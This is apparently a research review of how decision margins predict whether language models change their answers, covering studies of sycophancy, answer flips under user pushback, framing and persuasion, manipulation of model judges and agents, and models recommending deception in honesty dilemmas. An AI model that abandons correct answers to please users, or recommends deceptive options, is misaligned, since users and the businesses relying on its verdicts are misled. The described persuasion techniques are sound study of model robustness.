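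When the lines differed by one pixel, forced choices were right 49.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet participants asked for a coin toss in only 18.6% of the trials that allowed it. The share was 16.6% at two pixels and 2.1% at 30, with no sharp drop in between. A person with a fixed band of indifference would ask for a coin toss every time the difference in length fell inside the band and never when it fell outside. In 518 cases a participant asked for at least one coin toss for a given pair, but they asked all five times in only three of those cases.

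So participants were indifferent across a range of differences in length, but the range varied even within one person. This somewhat supports the ignorance explanation, because participants knew that one line was always longer, and imprecise perception was still enough to produce a range of indifference. The coin toss is also an imperfect measure of indifference, since people who disliked risk asked for it more often.

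Choices between lotteries are closer to a matter of preference. Duffy and Smith describe an experiment in which Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave people lists of choices between a sure payment and a lottery whose composition varied from row to row, and let them randomize between the two. Standard theory predicts that a person will randomize in at most one row of a list, the one where the options are exactly tied. More than 70% of participants randomized in two or more rows.

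In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested whether people ask for a coin toss only when two options seem about equal. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a pilot study with 15 such questions, 62 people could ask for a coin toss and another 60 had to choose a patient. The first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 74 for the other, and asked for a coin toss 275 times. The second group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient and 149 for the other.

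If people chose a coin toss because the patients seemed equal to them, dividing those 275 responses evenly should reproduce the result of the forced choices. An even split gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote, but they got 83% when people had to choose. The difference is statistically significant, although the test pools the votes and ignores that each person cast 15 of them. To produce it, people who wanted a coin toss would have had to favour the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to decide. Many of them apparently leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it.

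In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for why each person asked for coin tosses. Of the 106 participants who ever asked for one, 27% were best described by the theory that they did so when the difference between the patients was small, and this theory was among the three best for 61%. For another 21%, the best explanation was that they asked when both patients seemed highly deserving. A request for a coin toss is therefore an unreliable sign of a near tie.

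Conflict between values did not explain the requests well either. One model assumed that people ask for a coin toss unless one patient is sufficiently better on every feature, and it was not the best fit for any participant. But that requirement is much stricter than parity, which allows one option to be better overall while being worse in some respects. A 30-year-old with three children who has one drink a week could be a clearly better candidate than a childless 29-year-old who drinks heavily, despite being a year older.

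## Do language models change their answers most often on close choices?

In most experiments, language models change their answers more often on close choices, although some of the difference comes from how the experiments count changes. This is easier to test in models than in people. Researchers can ask a model the same question as many times as they like, and its earlier answers don't affect later ones unless the researchers include them in the prompt. It is harder to tell which choices a person finds close, partly because someone who answers the same question twice may remember the first answer.

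### Two measures of closeness

Researchers can measure how close a choice is by the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two answers. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that writes a paragraph before answering may answer differently if the paragraph is different. In these cases, researchers ask the same question repeatedly and measure how evenly the answers split.

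With two possible answers, the measures are closely related. If a model gives its more common answer with probability p, the gap is 2p − 1. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, estimate p from 21 answers to each moral question and define closeness as

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

This measure is 0 if all 21 answers agree, 0.38 if they split 17 to 4, and close to 1 if they split 11 to 10. It can't distinguish between degrees of certainty when the answers are unanimous. A model that would give the other answer 13% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving 21 identical answers, so the margin could be 1.9 in log-odds or 10.

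### Typing errors

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* measured how close each choice was by the probability gap. Its test set had 3,360 French multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and in two altered versions. The alterations removed apostrophes, removed accents (writing "ecole" for "école") or replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The lighter version changed 5% of words and the heavier one 10%, with half those rates for apostrophes. For each of six open models, the researchers took the questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form and sorted them into four equal groups by the size of the gap.

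The group with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that went from right to wrong, depending on the model and the version. For Qwen3-14B, the heavier edits turned about 11% of the correct answers in that group wrong, compared with less than 1% in the other three groups combined. The pattern was weakest for the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, where the figures were about 22% and 4%.

The edits also corrected some mistakes, as one would expect if they shifted close answers in no particular direction. The heavier edits changed Qwen3-32B's answers from right to wrong on 2.4% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 1.7%, so its accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

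A small lead was rarely enough by itself for an answer to change, because the typical edit was too weak to flip most close answers. For Qwen3-14B, the heavier edits reduced the correct answer's lead over its closest alternative by an average of 0.15 on a log scale across all questions, compared with 1.46 on questions where a correct answer turned wrong. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since looking only at answers that flipped also selects for large reductions in the lead.

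### Pushback from a user

Unlike typing errors, users who disagree with a model push it toward a particular answer. Huang and Zhang tested how eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to such users. They gave the models 240 short first-person accounts, such as one about pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable.

After collecting the 21 answers to each question, they replayed the question with one of the model's own majority answers, added one line from a user and asked for a final verdict. In the line they analysed most, the user claims to be "fairly confident" that the opposite verdict is right. A matched control was identical except that it omitted the user's line. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

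The control matters especially for close choices, because a model may change a close verdict just from being asked again. Huang and Zhang also replayed answers that the model had given only a minority of the time. Nine of ten models then tended to return to their usual verdict under pressure, almost regardless of what the user said. An experimenter who collected only one answer before pushing back would mistake some of these returns for deference to the user.

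Huang and Zhang counted an item as near the boundary if at least 4 of the 21 answers were in the minority. Across ten models, the opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger on these items than on items where all 21 answers agreed. When the user said only "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was similar, at 36.5 points. They left the eleventh model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the pooled figures because they added it to the study later.

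Claude Sonnet 5 showed the pattern most strongly. The opinion moved its verdicts by 91.7 points on its ten near-boundary items, compared with 25.5 points over the whole set. The near-boundary estimate is rough because it rests on so few items, and its 95% interval runs from 78.3 to 100 points.

Claude Opus 5 never changed its verdict, however close the choice was. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays of its first answers, but unlike the other models, it also had a record of its earlier reasoning.

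Sensitivity also depended on the wording. The opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, and the plain disagreement moved it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less after the opposing opinion (13.1 points) than after the plain disagreement (21.7). Both wordings were tested on the same items and the same first answers, so differences in closeness can't explain why the models differed in which wording moved them more.

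### Why settled items supply half the total

Items on which all 21 answers agreed still accounted for 53% to 60% of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Each of these items was much harder to flip, but there were many more of them, between 175 and 223 of the 240 items for each model.

The table breaks down the 25.5-point average for Sonnet 5. Huang and Zhang's published figures imply the approximate values in the first two rows.

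| Sonnet 5's first 21 answers | Items | Average effect (points) | Contribution to the overall average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | about 212 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| 1 to 3 in the minority | about 18 | about 80 | 6.3 |
| 4 or more in the minority | 10 | 91.7 | 3.8 |

Near-boundary items were about five times as easy to flip as settled ones, but there were 21 times as many settled items. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which questions the experimenter includes. With equal numbers of each, the same behaviour would have produced an average of about 55 points.

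The middle row suggests that answers are easy to change across a wide range of margins. Even when at most three of Sonnet 5's 21 answers disagreed with the rest, its answer was almost as easy to change as when the split was closer.

The wound item, for example, was in the settled group. Sonnet 5 called the narrator's action acceptable all 21 times and again in the control, but switched to calling it wrong after the user gave an opinion.

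### Close answers to arithmetic questions

Six of the models also answered questions about a simple program that repeatedly updates two counters. They had to say whether one counter would end up above or below a threshold. Huang and Zhang set the threshold so that some questions were close for the model and others were not. These questions have correct answers, whereas the researchers didn't treat any verdict on the moral questions as correct.

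Closeness mattered much less for some models on the arithmetic questions. On near-boundary items, the opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by only about 4 points, 60.9 points less than in the moral set. Haiku 4.5 moved by 68 to 75 points on almost all the arithmetic questions, so its flips also had little to do with closeness.

A flip can also be an improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given an opposing opinion, it often redid the arithmetic, and the opinion made it abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A higher flip rate near the boundary may therefore mean that a model is reconsidering the questions it finds hardest, or giving in on them.

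### What the slope alone would produce

The user's line could reduce the log-odds of keeping every verdict equally and still change close verdicts more often, because the logistic curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest in the middle. Suppose the line always reduces the log-odds by 2. If they start at 1, the chance that the model keeps its verdict falls from 73% to 27%, a drop of 46 points. If they start at 5, the chance falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, a drop of 4 points. The difference between the two drops is 42 points, close to the 39.7 that Huang and Zhang measured across ten models.

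These starting leads are only illustrative, but the same reasoning can fit Sonnet 5's results. A constant push would have to be at least 6.3 in log-odds to move its near-boundary verdicts by an average of 91.7 points. A push of that size would move settled verdicts by 17.5 points if each started with a lead of about 7.9. Without pressure, the model would then drop a settled verdict about once in 2,600 replays.

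Twenty-one answers are too few to tell whether the lead on a settled item is 4 or 8. So the slope alone could have produced the whole difference between close and settled items, but these results can't confirm it. To find out, researchers would need the models' log-probabilities or many more replays of the settled items. The arithmetic questions show that a model's sensitivity varies between tasks, which is a separate matter from whether it rises near a boundary.

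### When a model disagrees with itself

Repeated answers create another problem if an experiment has no matched control. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Some rewrites changed trivial details, others changed the narrator's point of view, and others added a persuasive remark. Four other models, from 2024 and 2025, then judged the dilemmas by blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or by giving no verdict.

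In the paper's main comparison, verdicts that blamed no one flipped most often (54.0%), followed by those that blamed everyone (50.6%), the narrator (29.8%) and the other party (8.9%). Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 30.2% for verdicts that blamed no one.

In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. The remark was meant to help him, so knowing that a verdict is close doesn't tell a persuader which words will move it the way they want.

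These verdicts may flip often because the dilemmas are close, but they are also rarer. The other party got the blame in 55.6% of the original verdicts, and most flips were to that verdict. A model that occasionally defaulted to its most common verdict would produce a similar pattern.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured closeness directly by asking each model about 200 of the dilemmas, 15 times each. They then calculated the normalized entropy of the answers, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five options. Higher entropy predicted more flips in all four models, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 in the main text (the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71). Their fitted curves put the flip rate at 15% to 25% for an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% for an entropy of 0.4.

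However, they counted a flip whenever the verdict on a rewritten dilemma differed from a single earlier answer to the original. At an entropy of 0.4, a model that wavers between two verdicts gives one about 66% of the time and the other 34%, so two answers to the unchanged dilemma would differ 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would differ only 3% of the time.

The models' own inconsistency could therefore explain most or all of the flips in the close dilemmas, but only a small part of those in the settled ones. The rewrites may still have affected close verdicts. A push toward the model's usual verdict reduces flips caused by inconsistency, while a push away from it adds flips, so large effects can cancel out and the flip rate doesn't measure how strong the pushes were.

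Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared how often different kinds of rewrite flipped models' verdicts with how often the models disagreed with themselves, which averaged 8.3%. Trivial changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, slightly below that average. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%, so they clearly had an effect of their own. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under trivial changes but flipped when the point of view changed.

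### Ambiguous to whom?

An experimenter can also decide in advance which questions should be close. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action (for example, whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run) and 680 in which both actions break some moral rule (for example, whether to agree to a relative's request for assisted suicide). Before each scenario they put a short, irrelevant story about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a foul smell.

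Stories can influence a model even when the choice isn't close. In clear scenarios, unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, would choose the moral action by more than 30 points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also reduced it, so the unpleasantness wasn't the whole cause. Across the models, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points compared with neutral ones. In the ambiguous scenarios, unpleasant stories had no statistically significant effect on Gemma-3-4B or GPT-4.1 compared with no story.

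A 30-point drop usually takes a larger push when the model starts out confident, so Llama's result is evidence against the idea that clear choices are safe.

The two groups reflect what people find ambiguous, though, and a scenario that people find obvious may be a close choice for a model. Close choices also differ between models. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the models largely agreed on which actions were more likely to be wrong, with a median correlation of 0.92 between pairs of models, but there was little overlap between the items near each model's boundary (a median correlation of 0.25). Someone looking for one model's near ties therefore can't rely on human judgment or on another model.

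### Small shifts and large ones

So far this section has covered how often close choices flip, but not how many flips come from close choices. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) partly answer the second question in *Framing Matters* by measuring how far each flip moved the distribution of a model's answers.

The researchers asked three small open models to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They then reframed each scenario to favour the option the model had rejected. One kind of framing retold the scenario in terms of values that support the rejected option. Another described the short-term consequences of the rejected option and the long-term consequences of the preferred one. A third described the rejected option more vividly. They also tested ordinary paraphrases as a baseline.

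The researchers sampled several answers for each version and took the majority answer as the model's decision. They then added the absolute changes in the two options' shares and called the shift small if the total was below 0.3. One share falls by as much as the other rises, so each changes by less than 15 percentage points in a small shift.

A small shift can flip a decision only if the leading option began with less than 65% of the answers, which counts here as a near tie. A large shift can also flip a near tie, such as a decision that started at 55%, so there are at least as many near-tie flips as small-shift flips.

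| Change to the scenario | Mistral-7B: decisions flipped | Mistral-7B: flips with a small shift | Qwen2.5-7B: decisions flipped | Qwen2.5-7B: flips with a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 36.3% | 4% | 47.2% | 23% |
| Paraphrase for comparison | 21.4% | 20% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Time horizon | 23.0% | 6% | 37.9% | 43% |
| Paraphrase for comparison | 15.9% | 28% | 19.8% | 21% |
| Vividness | 8.6% | 5% | 14.0% | 6% |
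| Paraphrase for comparison | 11.3% | 46% | 14.0% | 28% |

Most flips in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B involved a large shift. At least 43% of the flips that time framing caused in Qwen2.5-7B began near a tie, but the lower bound for Mistral-7B was at most 6% for every framing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different splits. Small-shift flips make up 24% to 47% of its framing flips in one table and 48% to 78% in another.

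Mistral-7B's low shares mean that the pushes were strong. When Hwang and colleagues reframed the values in a scenario, the model's answer shares moved by at least 15 points in about 46% of cases, and the decision flipped in about three quarters of those. Its decisions may still have been close to a tie, since a strong push moves close decisions a long way too.

Some of these pushes may have changed more than the framing. In one example, the researchers replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate". They intended both descriptions to preserve the facts, but a content moderator could reasonably treat them as different posts. Vivid descriptions, by contrast, caused no more flips than ordinary paraphrases in either model.

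## Why do some decisions with wide margins flip anyway?

A margin protects a decision only from pushes smaller than itself, and a short piece of text can give a language model a very large push. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that such text needs neither an argument nor a speaker who disagrees. They gave multiple-choice questions to six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each option. They asked each question again after showing the model six copies of a line such as "The answer is B", which named whichever wrong option the model had rated most probable. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when Hu and Qu only asked them to double-check.

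Extra text alone had much less effect. Six neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully, reversed 19.7% of correct answers, and six lines naming an option that didn't exist reversed 15.2%. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of expert professors raised the reversal rate from 66.5% to 79.4%, but attributing it to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. Six copies of the right answer also corrected 63.1% of the models' mistakes.

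Confidence, which Hu and Qu measured as the probability of the chosen option, was a weak guide to which answers would flip. They evaluated it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random answer that flipped had started with lower confidence than a random one that held. The median across combinations of model and question set was 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. The best combinations reached about 0.9, but some fell below 0.5, meaning the answers that flipped tended to be the more confident ones.

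Less confident answers flipped somewhat more often, at a rate of 77.3% for those that started with a probability below 0.9, but answers that started above 0.99 still flipped between 52% and 70% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0.99 leads every rival by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 in log-odds, so the repeated line must have shifted more than half of these answers by more than that. On average, the flips went well past a tie, with the probability of the suggested option rising from 0.06 to about 0.85.

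Confidence may predict flips weakly partly because it doesn't measure the margin. Some of the questions had ten options. If one option has a probability of 0.5 and its nine rivals share the rest equally, it leads each of them by 2.2 in log-odds. An option with a probability of 0.6 and a single rival at 0.4 leads by only 0.4, although its confidence is higher. This can't explain the flips at confidence above 0.99, where every rival is far behind.

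### When models rate their own confidence

Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers written by other models. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how easily the verdicts of two such judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, changed on 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral invitation to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed or giving reasons. This flipped 49% of verdicts overall, and citing experts flipped 74%.

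The flip rate was 43% for the 83 pairs on which the judges had agreed and 75% for the 17 on which they had disagreed. Agreement therefore helped predict flips, but it is only a rough sign of a wide margin, because two judges can both narrowly prefer the same answer or firmly prefer different ones.

Dutta and Moharir conclude that confidence does not predict robustness. Their confidence scores were numbers from 0 to 100 that the judge models gave with their verdicts, not probabilities taken from the models' outputs. Every score was between 70 and 100, and about half of these verdicts flipped, so a high score did not guarantee robustness. But this doesn't show whether verdicts scored 95 were harder to flip than verdicts scored 75, and the narrow range of scores makes that difficult to test.

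In a second experiment, the researchers chose which answer the challenger would support without regard to the judge's first verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts flipped. The published figures imply that about 8.8 of those 19.4 percentage points were switches to the answer the challenger supported, and about 10.6 were switches away from an answer the challenger had just endorsed. A challenge like this can reverse a decision, but it doesn't let the challenger choose the result. The figures also imply that challenges to the judge's first verdict succeeded only about 18% of the time, far below the 49% in the first experiment. The choice of which answer to support doesn't account for that difference.

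Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found a model whose more confident answers were easier to change. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hateful posts, rating their confidence from 0 to 5. They then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. For Qwen 2.5-7B, answers that never changed had an average initial confidence of 2.85, while answers that flipped had averages of 3.59 to 4.01, depending on how many messages it took.

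As expected, GPT-4o-mini's average starting confidence was higher for answers that didn't flip (4.56) than for those that did (4.11 to 4.34). Three other models were broadly similar. Llama 3.2-3B was a partial exception, since its answers that flipped after one message had started with higher confidence (4.36) than those that didn't flip (3.96).

The mix of questions may explain Qwen 2.5-7B's result. In the plain version of the experiment, it abandoned correct answers on about 95% of the hate-speech items but only 47% of the general-knowledge ones, so few of the answers it kept were about hate speech. If the model tended to give its hate-speech judgments higher confidence ratings, the answers it kept would have lower average confidence than the ones it abandoned, even if higher confidence made the model more likely to keep an answer within each subject.

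Asking for the ratings also changed the results. When the researchers didn't ask, Qwen 2.5-7B changed its answer on only 39% of the hate-speech items. Asking for a rating made the answers less robust in 12 of the 18 combinations of six models and three subjects. Because asking for a self-rating can change how strongly the model reacts to a push, the rating isn't a neutral measure of the margin.

### Measuring the margin and the push separately

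A high flip rate can come from thin margins, strong pushes or both. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two separately in 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the margin, S, as the log-odds of a correct answer, a, over a plausible wrong one, b, averaged over both orders of the options. If S₀ is the margin without pressure and Sₜ is the margin under a manipulation t, the push is S₀ − Sₜ. They kept only questions where the model favored a without pressure and had answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts without seeing the options.

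They tested 13 manipulations. In eight of them, the prompt endorsed the wrong answer. In four of those eight, the user claimed to believe the answer, each time with a different degree of certainty. In the other four, the user cited an expert, another person or a majority, or offered money for the answer. The remaining five manipulations were controls that added social context without endorsing an answer, for example by stating that the user was a professor.

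| Manipulation | Share of correct answers flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user is very sure of it | 47% |
| Another person endorses it | 46% |
| The user offers a bribe for it | 33% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it but is very unsure | 17% |
| Each of the five controls | less than 1% |

Every item faced all 13 manipulations, so the starting margins were the same for each manipulation, and the differences in the table come from the manipulations themselves. Their order was also much the same from model to model, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between a single model's ranking and the overall one.

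To compare two versions of a model on the same item, De Marez and colleagues split the difference between their margins under pressure into two parts:

Sₜ(2) − Sₜ(1) = [S₀(2) − S₀(1)] + [push(1) − push(2)]

The first bracket is the gain in the starting margin. The second is positive if the manipulation pushes version 2 less than version 1.

The researchers used this to study instruction tuning, which further trains a base model that only continues text to follow requests. They compared 23 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75 logits. The second bracket had a median of −2.67, so the manipulations pushed the tuned models harder. The gain in margin outweighed this, and the flip rate on the same items fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

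These raw figures are hard to interpret because tuning also stretched the scale, making margins vary 3.9 times as much in tuned models as in base models. Stretching the scale doesn't by itself make an answer safer, because it enlarges the pushes as much as the margins. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each model's figures by the standard deviation of its own starting margins. On this scale, tuning raised the margin by 1.10 standard deviations but reduced the push by only 0.15, with a 95% interval from an increase of 0.19 to a reduction of 0.49.

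The tuned models favored the truth by wider margins, but the study found no clear sign that they were less sensitive relative to the spread of their own margins. The interval is consistent with either a modest reduction in sensitivity or a small increase.

The benefit of tuning also depended on model size. When De Marez and colleagues compared flip rates under the manipulation that worked best on each model, the tuned version flipped less often in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning increased sensitivity even after the adjustment for scale. Larger tuned models had wider margins and were less sensitive than smaller tuned ones. Because the average benefit varies so much with size, the overall drop of seven points might not hold in another collection of models. The paired comparison also covers only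 87 distinct questions.

### Why bribery barely responded to wider margins

How much tuning reduced flips depended on the manipulation. It lowered the flip rate by 9.1 percentage points when users stated a belief and by 6.3 when they cited an expert, another person or a majority. For bribes, it lowered the rate by only 0.7 points, and the 95% interval includes zero.

The gain in margin was the same in all three cases because the researchers measured it before applying any pressure. Even after the bribe, the tuned model's margin on a typical item was 7.19 logits larger than the base model's. But across 3,588 comparisons, the tuned model kept its answer in 327 where the base model flipped, and flipped in 301 where the base model kept its answer.

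The median margin can rise without lowering the flip rate, which depends on items whose margins are close to the size of the push. Suppose a bribe pushes every answer by 2. A base model has margins of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10 on five items, so only the first answer flips. After tuning, its margins on the same items are 3, 1, 16, 19 and 21. The median has risen from 6 to 16, but one answer still flips, now the second instead of the first. The large gains on the other three items made no difference because those answers were already safe.

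### The same argument, different models

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after each correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The models changed between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers.

Language models also wrote the arguments, and the researchers tested many pairings of arguer and target. The choice of target model explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while the choice of arguer explained 12.0%. An argument that was strong for one model was thus often weak for another. Flip rates also varied by subject, averaging 80.8% across the models for questions about moral disputes and 20.9% for elementary mathematics.

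Both margins and sensitivity could contribute to these differences. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't measure margins, but they found that first answers with more hedging words were more likely to flip, which suggests that margins contributed.

In another comparison, which kept the margins fixed, each model saw the same arguments with and without a note claiming that it had written the argument in an earlier session. Without the note, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.1 flipped at almost the same rate, 23.0% and 23.4%. The note raised Gemma's rate by 0.9 points and GPT-5.1's by 7.0. The simplest explanation is that the note influenced GPT-5.1 more, but GPT-5.1 may also have had more answers that were already close to flipping.

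### Ten items and three kinds of push

The margin can predict flips almost perfectly or barely at all, depending on how much the pushes vary. For example, two experiments might use the same ten items, with margins from 0.5 to 5. In the first, every push is close to 1. In the second, the pushes range from 0 to 8 and are almost unrelated to the margins.

| Margin | Push near 1 | Result | Push from 0 to 8 | Result |
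|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | flips | 5.5 | flips |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | flips | 1.9 | flips |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | holds | 6.4 | flips |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | holds | 0.0 | holds |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | holds | 7.2 | flips |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | holds | 4.6 | flips |
| 3.5 | 0.9 | holds | 2.7 | holds |
| 4.0 | 1.1 | holds | 0.9 | holds |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | holds | 3.8 | holds |
| 5.0 | 1.2 | holds | 8.0 | flips |

In the first experiment, only the two items with the narrowest margins flip, so ranking the items by margin separates the flipped items from the rest without error, and the AUROC is 1. In the second, six items flip, including the one with the widest margin, while an item with a margin of 2 does not flip. The flipped item has the narrower margin in 18 of the 24 possible pairs of one flipped and one unflipped item, so the AUROC is 0.75.

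The second set of pushes is typical of pushes that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. With such pushes, an item with a margin of m flips with probability 1 − m/8, which is 94% for the thinnest margin and 38% for the widest. On average, about 66% of the items flip, and a random flipped item has a thinner margin than a random unflipped one 75% of the time.

The margin can stop predicting flips entirely if larger margins come with larger pushes. Suppose each push is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and three times the item's own margin. Every item then flips two thirds of the time, and the margin predicts flips no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Across models, De Marez and colleagues found that those with larger margins also tended to move further under the same pressure. In an image classifier, a steep slope can similarly enlarge both the margin and the push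 from a small change to the image.

Hu and Qu's results fall between the last two cases. Their repeated line flipped 66.5% of correct answers, and confidence had a median AUROC of 0.62. Highly varied pushes could produce those numbers, especially if the more confident answers also received somewhat larger pushes, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened. Huang and Zhang found that models changed close moral verdicts far more often than settled ones. That finding is also compatible with varied pushes, because it only requires that many pushes were too small to flip a settled verdict.

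An experiment can make the margin look useless, even if it matters, when nearly every answer flips or nearly every answer holds. If all ten pushes were above 5, all ten items would flip and there would be nothing to predict. Something close to this happened with Llama-3.1-8B. The margin can also look useless when an experiment includes only confident answers. With pushes between 0 and 8, an item with a margin of 4.5 flips 44% of the time and one with a margin of 5 flips 38% of the time, a difference that is easy to miss in a small sample. Huang, Kwak and An used only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, which may have removed some of the closest choices for the other models too.

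### Does reasoning make an answer more stable?

Most of these experiments recorded the model's answer without letting it reason first. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without reasoning in dilemmas where honesty means giving something up and the model must recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. When the model had to answer at once, it favoured honesty in about 80% of cases. Reasoning made honest recommendations more common, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect.

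Yuan and colleagues then disturbed each model by paraphrasing the dilemma, having the model generate new reasoning for the same dilemma, or adding random noise to its internal activations. With each method, deceptive recommendations flipped more often than honest ones. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of the model's internal space. Reasoning moves the model through this space, so it tends to end up in one of the honest regions.

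Some of this difference arises because honest answers are more common. If a model answers each dilemma twice, with fresh reasoning each time, an honest answer followed by a deceptive one is exactly as likely as the reverse. Because deceptive answers are rarer, the same number of flips makes up a larger share of them. If 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers will on average flip four times as often, whatever the shape of the model's internal space.

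Yuan and colleagues ran another test that deals with this problem better. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded which option it would choose. They used cases where reasoning had changed the model's answer, half ending in honesty and half in deception. Runs of consecutive honest choices were longer than runs of deceptive ones. Deceptive runs were relatively short even when the model finally recommended deception, which the number of honest answers alone doesn't easily explain.

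The models assigned probabilities above 0.9 to their final recommendations, including the deceptive ones that flipped so easily. But a probability recorded after the reasoning describes only the last step. Suppose 55% of a model's reasoning attempts lead to the deceptive option and 45% lead to the honest one, each with a final probability of 0.95. The chosen option leads by 2.9 in log-odds after any one attempt, but over many attempts the deceptive option leads by only about 0.2. Someone who measured the margin only after the model had finished reasoning would mistake a near tie for a firm decision.

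Reading the reasoning may not reveal the problem either. The researchers removed the conclusions from reasoning written by Gemma 27B and asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict the recommendations. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

None of the three disturbances was an attempt to persuade the model, so the experiments don't show whether reasoning would help a model resist a line such as "The answer is B" or only give it more room to justify following it. When Hu and Qu asked their models to explain their new answers, the models justified them with reasons based on the content of the question in 95% of the explanations, and almost never mentioned the repeated line.

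## What does a manipulator gain by tipping close choices?

Tipping a single close choice does the decider little harm. Suppose someone tricks the purchasing agent into buying from supplier B when supplier A leads by 61 to 60. The company ends up with a supplier that is one point worse. When a choice is flipped, the decider loses exactly the margin, and a push flips the choice only if it exceeds the margin, so the loss is always smaller than the push. Someone who can push the agent by two points can therefore make the company lose less than two points on any contract.

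### The bounded-loss argument

The average loss is much smaller than this limit. Suppose A and B compete for 1,000 contracts, and A's lead is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10 points. If B can push the agent by one point, it wins about 50 extra contracts, those where A leads by less than a point. The company loses an average of half a point on each, or 25 points in total. If B can push by two points, it wins about 100 extra contracts, and the company loses an average of one point on each, or 100 points in total. Doubling the push doubles the number of flips but quadruples the loss, so weak pushes do little damage.

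The argument that tipping close choices is harmless needs four premises:

1. Only the decider's losses matter.
2. The loss from a series of decisions is the sum of the losses from each one.
3. The decider's scores are right.
4. The manipulator has no control over the options.

### Who gets the business

Tipping close choices can shift a lot of business between suppliers even when the company loses little on each contract. Suppose 1,000 contracts have an average margin of half a point. If a manipulator steered all of them, the company would lose at most 500 points, the sum of the margins, but one supplier could get all the business.

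Suppose that on half of 1,000 contracts, A scores 52 for price and 70 for labour standards (61 overall), while B scores 70 and 51 (60.5). On the other half, A scores 52 and 69 (60.5), while B scores 70 and 52 (61). An uninfluenced agent gives each supplier 500 contracts. If B can shift the agent's comparison by more than half a point in its favour, it wins all 1,000. The company's total score then falls by 250 points out of 61,000, or 0.4%.

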